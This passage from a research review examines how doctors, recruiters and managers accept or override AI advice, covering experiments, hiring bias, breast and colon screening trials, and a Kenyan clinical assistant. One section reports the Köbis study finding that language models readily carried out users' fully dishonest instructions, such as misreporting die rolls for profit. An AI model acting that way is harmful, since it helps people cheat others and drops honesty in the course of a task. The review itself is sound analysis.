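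Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher who wants a "clinically significant" mistake may write one that an attentive doctor can recognise, whereas a tool's own mistakes often occur in cases that are difficult for everyone. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping GPT-4's own errors, but this gave them only four or five for each format.

Whoever prepares a written case has already decided which facts matter, as with the heart tracing that GPT-4 received in words. The doctor also can't examine the patient, order a test or wait a day to see what happens, which are the usual ways to discover that a recommendation is wrong. On the other hand, a participant has no patients waiting and knows that researchers are studying her decisions, so she may check more carefully than usual. Nobody can tell from the vignettes which of these differences matters more.

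One trial with real patients hints that doctors may adopt less of a tool's output in practice than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether specialists copied the assessments of a chatbot that had assisted with the consultation. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their clinical notes from those of specialists without the chatbot. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt its content directly. The same result would be expected if the specialists had hardly read the chatbot's assessments, in which case they would have missed its good advice as well as its bad.

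## Experiments with recruiters, managers and lay decision-makers

Like the doctors in the experiments above, people who choose job applicants or make business forecasts sometimes accept bad advice or ignore good advice. Experiments outside medicine help explain when each mistake is likely.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In most of their experiments, participants used application files to predict how well MBA students had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

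Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people moved their estimates further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation". Participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and could revise their estimates after receiving advice.

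Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm make errors, and they had to accept its forecasts or do without them. Logg's participants knew little about their algorithm's record and could adjust their own estimates part of the way toward its advice. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

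Logg and her colleagues also found that participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

People can react against errors only if they notice them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of the participants saw three wrong figures first and the rest saw three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they had to find the errors themselves, so some may not have realised how many of the first figures were wrong.

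This evidence suggests that aversion would be more common in pricing than in hiring, because a manager who follows a bad price recommendation may see sales fall within a week, while a recruiter who follows a bad recommendation to reject someone never learns that it was bad.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

A better tool could in theory lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth €10 to a recruiter, and a careful check costs her €2 and always reveals the right answer. If her tool is right 75% of the time, following it earns her €7.50 on average and checking earns €8, so she checks. If the tool is right 85% of the time, following it earns €8.50, so she stops checking, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

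This simplifies a model from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired them through a freelancing platform to review 44 applications each for a software job and choose whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's maths ability. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy.

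Some recruiters worked alone. The others each had one of three tools, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. The table shows results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

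The recruiters with the weaker tool were about one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap was larger on a ten-point scale that took confidence into account, but its statistical significance was only borderline.

Recruiters with the better tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, although the title of Dell'Acqua's paper suggests that the tool made them inattentive. Those with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds more. Popular accounts have exaggerated the result. In Dell'Acqua's data, recruiters with the better tool made slightly better decisions than those with no tool, though the difference was not statistically significant. But Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), says they made worse decisions.

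The table also shows a larger effect in the other direction. Recruiters with the better tool were right only 74% of the time, although they would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied every recommendation. They must therefore have rejected far more good recommendations than bad ones. Even recruiters who knew their tool was almost never wrong followed it only about 85% of the time. Those with more hiring experience gained less from the near-perfect tool than the others did, much like Logg's national security forecasters.

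Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a lower-quality AI, but this is a weak reason to buy a worse tool. His model assumes that a check always finds the right answer, whereas the recruiters who worked alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications. An employer that cared only about picking good mathematicians would have done best to adopt the better tool's choices without having recruiters review them. It would need one of the reasons discussed earlier to justify keeping recruiters involved.

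### Tasks inside and outside a model's competence

A recruiter who knows that her tool is right 85% of the time knows how far to trust it in general. Users of a general-purpose language model often don't know even that, because the model may do one task very well and fail at another that looks no harder. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested how professionals cope with this.

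A 2023 working paper describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks, on developing and launching a new product, was within GPT-4's capabilities. Compared with consultants without GPT-4, those with it completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated over 40% higher.

For another task, the researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed the meaning of its figures. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A short training session on using GPT-4 did not help. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, so a client could have found them more convincing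 even though they were wrong more often.

Newer models may well solve that problem, but the consultants' difficulty remains for any model that is strong on most tasks and weak on a few, because users aren't told which kind of task they are facing. An average of c and d across all of a firm's work would hide this difference, so the firm needs separate figures for each kind of task.

### Screening applicants with a biased tool

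Many employers keep a person in the hiring process partly to catch discrimination by software. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested whether people do catch it. The 528 participants chose applicants for 16 jobs, which ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and chose three people to interview.

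The CVs that the researchers compared were about equally good. All the applicants were men, and their names and membership of student or heritage groups indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each participant completed one round without AI and one round each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias imitated that of real language models. In comparisons of white and Black applicants, for example, about 83% of the moderately biased recommendations favoured the white men.

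Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With biased AI, they chose the recommended group up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI's bias whether it matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so they were not just using the tool to justify their own prejudices. Under some conditions, the recommendations could influence even participants who considered them poor or unimportant.

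When five people could all do the job, choosing any one of them isn't a mistake, and a recruiter who uses the software to break a tie is behaving sensibly. The wrong appears only when someone adds up the choices, so an employer that wants to catch it has to compare the rates at which it selects different groups. Asking each recruiter to be vigilant won't reveal it, because this isn't quite the error of commission from Skitka's flight simulator, where a gauge on the screen showed that the aid was wrong.

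Some participants took an implicit association test before they started. The test measures how quickly a person pairs social groups with ideas, in this case race with status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of applicants who went against the job's stereotype by 13%, which is useful but small compared with the tool's effect.

### Delegating dishonesty

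In Wilson's experiment, the bias came from the tool and carried over into people's decisions. People can also use a tool to do something they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using tasks in which participants could earn more by cheating. In one task, participants were paid more for reporting higher die rolls.

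Some participants reported the die rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing data to train it on, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Requests for cheating rose when participants could use training data or goals. With goals, participants could choose "profit" without telling the machine to lie, and only 12% to 16% remained honest. The effect appeared both when participants chose to delegate and when they had to.

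Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. People did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of the human agents, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These experiments concern delegation, which goes a step beyond decision support, because nobody reviewed the machine's report before it counted. They are still relevant to the tools in this report, since someone also has to set the goal of a recommendation system. A manager who asks pricing software to maximise revenue may get recommendations that exploit customers in ways he would not have proposed in a meeting. The employee who approves each price may not know how the software arrived at it. To hold the right person accountable,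 the firm has to record who chose the goal and the training data, as well as who approved the output.

### Accountability and the cost of disagreeing

Employers often hope that people will check a tool's advice more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as response time, did not have the same effect. An employer who holds recruiters accountable only for how many applications they process should therefore not expect them to check the tool's advice more carefully.

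The result for professionals is less clear. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in 1998, telling them that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Money is another way to give people a stake in the outcome. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and found no improvement. The sum was small and few could win it, so this is not strong evidence against incentives in general.

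Effort may also be the wrong remedy for many errors, because neither pressure nor payment will help people who don't know what a mistake looks like. Beck's participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work made people reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and there was no difference after statistical adjustment.

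This complicates the advice that hospitals and employers should require a written reason for every override. If people have to give a reason only when they disagree with the tool, they will probably disagree less, including when they are right. Whether that raises or lowers accuracy depends on how good their overrides were. An employer could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the person followed the tool.

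Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus or the opening errors. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations measure such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But the AI was wrong on four of the seven figures that counted, which favoured sceptics. If a sceptic rejected 75% of wrong figures and 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejected 65% and 10%, the sceptic would be slightly more accurate in this experiment, at 77% against 76%. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the enthusiast would be much more accurate, at 87.5% against 79.5%.

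### Deciding before seeing the advice

Dermatologists who gave their own answer first rarely changed it, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people answer first as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick judgements to make people think.

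The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

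When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion named the right ingredient in 8% of their answers, compared with 27% for people using the designs that forced them to think and 49% for people without AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

Over all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference. Participants named the right ingredient in 57% of cases with them and 56% without them, compared with 42% for people with no AI. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. In the earlier formula, the forcing designs raised d but lowered c enough to cancel the benefit. They would still be worthwhile where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

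The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial decision to a delay. A 30-second wait for each of 300 job applications would add two and a half hours to a recruiter's work, and an initial decision takes as long as judging the application unaided. An employer who bought the tool to save recruiters' time would lose much of that saving with either design.

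On average, participants liked the forcing designs only slightly less than the immediate suggestions. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, which was not a significant difference. They did find the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a firm that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer may end up with the one that misleads them most.

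The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped everyone identify the right ingredient more often, but only those who enjoyed mental effort got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

### How far these tasks resemble work in a firm

Dell'Acqua's experiment came closest to ordinary work. Its participants were professional recruiters who believed that a client would use their choices. But their task had a single criterion, skill at maths, and a known right answer. A real employer also wants someone who is reliable and easy to work with, and managers may disagree about what matters most.

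In Wilson's experiment, the main candidates differed in little except race. When one applicant is clearly better, a recruiter has a reason to resist a biased recommendation, so the 90% figure is probably near the top of what an employer would see. However, participants had nearly 50 seconds for each CV, and a busy recruiter may have less. Even a much smaller bias can do serious harm when a tool screens thousands of applicants.

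The die-roll experiments least resemble business decisions. An anonymous participant who cheats gains a little money and risks nothing, whereas a manager who sets a dishonest goal for pricing software risks his job and possibly prosecution. The manager may also gain far more, and his colleagues may expect him to hit a revenue target. The experiments make it plausible that vague goals encourage wrongdoing in firms, but they can't show how often it happens.

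All of these experiments were also short. Someone who uses a tool every day for a year may learn where it fails or may stop checking for errors, and only a firm's own records of overrides can show which happened.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

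People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the law or a duty to applicants requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with that person unaided, and the tool helps. If an employer claims that human review makes the tool's decisions more accurate, the relevant comparison is with the tool alone, and on average the claim is false.

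The average covers very different cases. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement.

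If that is right, human review will add less accuracy as tools improve, as the arithmetic of reliance also implies. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most research on language models, but the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it fits the same pattern.

The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing from fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that was not statistically significant by itself (g = 0.19). The consultants' improvement on product development fits this pattern. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

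The averages may not apply to a particular workplace, because results varied enormously between experiments and the participants ranged from doctors to crowdworkers. The comparison with the better performer is also slightly harsh, since in a small experiment the higher of two scores is partly luck. And the meta-analysis uses whatever performance measure the researchers chose, so it does not count whether anyone explained a decision to an applicant or heard her objection.

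In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to AI in advance. On average these showed a gain (g = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could be a loss. A recruitment department could try the same approach by having software check required qualifications while recruiters read the covering letters.

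## Results from tools in use

Experiments show how people respond to advice, but not whether patients end up healthier or firms hire better people. Trials in working clinics and firms' own records give more direct evidence of those outcomes, although they often measure something easier to count than what patients or applicants care about.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and it also affected how much human attention each woman received by choosing whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram.

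The detection figures in the table come from Sánchez. The rest come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
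| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They are often aggressive, so a method that found more cancers overall but missed more of these could do harm. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met that standard. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%. Even so, a programme short of radiologists has good reason to adopt software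 that finds more cancers with much less reading.

The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Reading with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have caused harm later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others may have been harmless. The higher sensitivity does not show how many were harmless, because every cancer found counts as a success in that measure.

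The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, says in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. She may be right, but the trial did not find a clear fall in interval cancers, which the argument depends on. Later screening rounds could provide better evidence, because if the software mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the women screened with it should have fewer left to find next time.

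The benefit may also differ between places and groups. An expert pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI had no data on race or ethnicity. In the UK trial MIA, AI could increase detection by 10.4% (Pickover, 2026, *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*), compared with 29% in Sweden.

### More polyps found in colonoscopy

In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on live video while the doctor examines the bowel. Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are benign growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports two early trials with large effects. Wang and colleagues (2019) studied 1,058 patients and found a rate of 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Repici and colleagues (2020) studied 685 patients and found a rate of 54.8% with the software and 40.4%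 without it. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

Later trials support the main result. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where patients had two examinations in a row, the share of adenomas that doctors missed in the first one fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software.

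*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that detection of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become dangerous, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7% with the software. For every 100 patients, doctors using it find an adenoma in eight more people but an advanced growth in only about one more. Current guidance makes no firm recommendation for or against routine use.

Extra findings also have drawbacks. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software on 1,356 people in Taiwan, in settings where doctors already found many adenomas. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup, people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, but under US guidelines they meant more intensive follow-up. Some of those patients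 will have further colonoscopies because of growths that might never have troubled them.

A hospital also needs evidence about the product it plans to buy. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combines 48 trials, found that one system raised the detection rate by 26% in relative terms and another by 15%.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

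Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult into its electronic records. As the clinical officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

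Staff of Penda and OpenAI published the first large study of the current version, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

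*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A modest effect was hard to detect because failures were rarer than the researchers had expected.

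The notes did improve. Reviewers were clearly more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. One explanation for the contrast is that the benefits of better care take longer than 14 days to appear, or appear only in rare cases. Another is that the tool, because it reads the notes, improves them more than it improves care.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper not yet peer-reviewed, reports a study in Nigeria that supports the second explanation. Community health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans.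 The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, although the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. Their review did little to filter the advice, since they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

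In the Kenyan trial, the more obvious problem was that clinicians ignored advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. That figure may be too high, because the panel worked from records, and a clinical officer may know that a patient cannot pay for another test or has already had one elsewhere. The Nigerian result is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

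Clinicians also accepted some harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's clinics in mid-2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other encounters, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk present in their first notes.

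Korom and colleagues report a more reassuring audit of an early version of the tool. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe output. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful, the team would have been expected to find about eight. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, and the reviewers may also have defined harm differently. A clinic that says its tool is safe should therefore state who checked it and what they counted as harm.

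### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Nobody can easily tell what would have happened if the Kenyan clinicians had followed every alert. Firms have the same difficulty when managers override a hiring test.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and some often chose a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

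Suppose a manager does this ten times, and the ten yellow workers stay as long as her green ones. This would not show that her overrides were good. She picked those ten from a larger group of yellow applicants, so they were probably better than most. She also doesn't know how long the ten green applicants she passed over would have stayed. They might have stayed longer than either group.

Conversely, if overrides are most common at workplaces that people want to leave, overriding will look harmful even where it makes no difference.

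Hoffman and his colleagues compared managers who faced similar applicants and found that those who overrode the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. In cases where a firm passed over an applicant the test had rated green but hired that person later, those workers stayed longer than the yellow-rated applicants managers had chosen first. They found little sign that managers were giving up length of service for higher output.

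This is strong evidence for firms like these, though it comes from records rather than a randomised trial. The managers had met the applicants, so they presumably had some useful information that the test lacked, but on average their mistakes and biases outweighed it. The result agrees with Grove and Meehl's suspicion that overrides tend to be wrong. It also fills part of the gap they noticed, because these managers deliberately went against a recommendation.

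A minority of the overrides may still have been good. A firm that has managers record their reasons for overriding the tool could compare how the hires turned out for each kind of reason. For example, "she has done this job before" might prove a better reason than "she seemed keen".

### When merchants know more than the tool

In a 2020 paper in *Management Science*, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven planning tool. The overrides lowered profitability by nearly 6% on average. They raised it for products in the growth stage but lowered it for mature and declining products.

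The difference is probably due to the amount of data. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, but a merchant may know that a popular car model is about to reach the age at which that part wears out. For a part that has sold for years, the sales record already reflects most of what the merchant knows, so changing the recommendation mainly adds error.

An experiment matters because merchants don't override at random. If they order more of a part when they expect demand to rise soon, profits will rise after their overrides even if the tool would have done just as well. Comparing results with and without the merchants' power to override avoids this problem.

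Given this result, a firm can leave overrides open for new products and ask for stronger evidence on old ones, which is more useful than always trusting either the tool or the merchant. This is close to Lange's first and fourth conditions for withholding deference, that the case lies outside the tool's validated record or that the person has a reason the tool does not account for. The retailer found where to draw the line between new and old products by measuring the gain in money. A hospital would have more trouble doing so because it has no single unit for adding up a patient's outcomes.

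### Job interviews led by AI

Recent field experiments have used software at an earlier stage of hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and decided whom to hire.

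Recruiters offered jobs to 9.7% of applicants interviewed by the AI, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still there after a month rose by 17%. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

These figures show that more people got jobs and kept them, but not that each person hired was better suited to the work. The number of people who started and the number still employed a month later rose by almost the same proportion, so a worker who started after an AI interview was about as likely to stay as any other. An employer with many vacancies still gains by filling more of them with workers of the same quality. Applicants gain too, as long as the firm has room for them all. If the number of posts were fixed, each extra offer to one applicant would mean one fewer for another.

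Unlike most of the decision support in earlier sections, this software gathers information for a recruiter to judge, so she does not receive a verdict that she might simply adopt. She can also check the interview itself if an applicant complains.

In another 2025 field experiment, *Better Together*, Ada Aka, Emil Palikot and two colleagues randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job either to ordinary CV screening or to a process that began with an AI-led video interview. Those who got through met the same human interviewers, who did not know which route each person had taken. About 53% of candidates from the AI route passed, compared with 29% from the ordinary one. The AI route also tended to select younger people with less experience. An experienced applicant who lost her place might reasonably ask whether she interviewed worse or whether the software favoured a style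 of answer that younger people tend to give, and the higher pass rate does not show which.

### An accurate tool that passed over sicker patients

A tool can meet its target and still treat people unjustly if the target is wrong, as with the algorithm mentioned earlier that used health spending as a proxy for illness. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited it in a 2019 paper in *Science*. US health systems used the algorithm to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, and chose patients for a programme of extra care based on those predictions. The programme gave them more of nurses' time and easier access to appointments.

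Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At any score, the two groups later had about the same costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the threshold had corresponded to the same level of illness for both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above it instead of 17.7%.

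The algorithm did not use race as an input. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

Doctors could also enrol patients whose scores fell below the automatic threshold, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the disparity. A better choice of target would have corrected far more. As in Wilson's hiring experiment, people could see the pattern only by adding up the cases.

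Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a fairly simple remedy, a version that combined predictions of health with predictions of cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same scores, by 84%. In 2021, members of the team published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations to write down what a tool should ideally predict, compare that with what it actually predicts, and test the difference for each group.

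A 2024 US rule required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination by decision support tools. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. These figures may have improved since. A hospital that tested only for accuracy would have approved the algorithm that Obermeyer audited, because it did predict costs.

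### Average benefit and the single decision

A clinic that adopts a tool and a clinician who follows its advice for one patient must justify different decisions. Suppose clinicians at a hypothetical clinic treat 100 of every 1,000 patients wrongly. With a tool, they correct 50 of those errors but make 30 new ones, so they treat 80 patients wrongly.

The clinic can defend the tool to all 1,000 patients in advance because it lowers each patient's risk of wrong treatment from 10% to 8%. This defence assumes that nobody can predict who will be among the 30. If most of the 30 come from a small group whose language the tool handles badly, members of that group can fairly say that the clinic has improved other people's care by making theirs worse. Black patients could have said the same about the algorithm that ranked them by cost, and an average over all patients would not have answered their objection.

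For one of the 30 patients, the tool recommended penicillin, and the clinician accepted the recommendation without checking her record, which mentioned an allergy. The tool improves care on average, which is a reason to have it but not a reason to ignore the allergy. The clinic could have had the benefit of the tool and still avoided this error.

If instead nothing in the record or the examination pointed against the recommendation, then by Grove and Meehl's argument the clinician was right to follow it, even if the decision turns out badly, and the tool's average performance provides most of the justification. This holds only because she looked for a reason to think that this patient was different and found none. How thoroughly she has to look depends on the stakes and the time she has, and some checks, such as checking for an allergy, take only seconds.

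In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. A judge justifies a thief's sentence by citing the law, while a legislator justifies the law by its effects. On this view, a clinician might say that she followed hospital policy and leave the hospital to justify the policy by its average results. That is a fair answer if the policy specifies when to depart from the tool and she followed it. If the policy is only to follow the tool, she has passed the question on to the hospital, which still has to explain to the patient why nobody checked the tool's output.

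A single decision can also be justified when the average benefit is in doubt. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician at a Penda clinic, credits AI Consult with a child's diagnosis that she would have missed "on any other day". She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The child's condition justified the referral, and would have done so even if the tool did not benefit patients overall. But this is only one case, and the trial of nearly 10,000 patients could not show that the tool reduced treatment failures.

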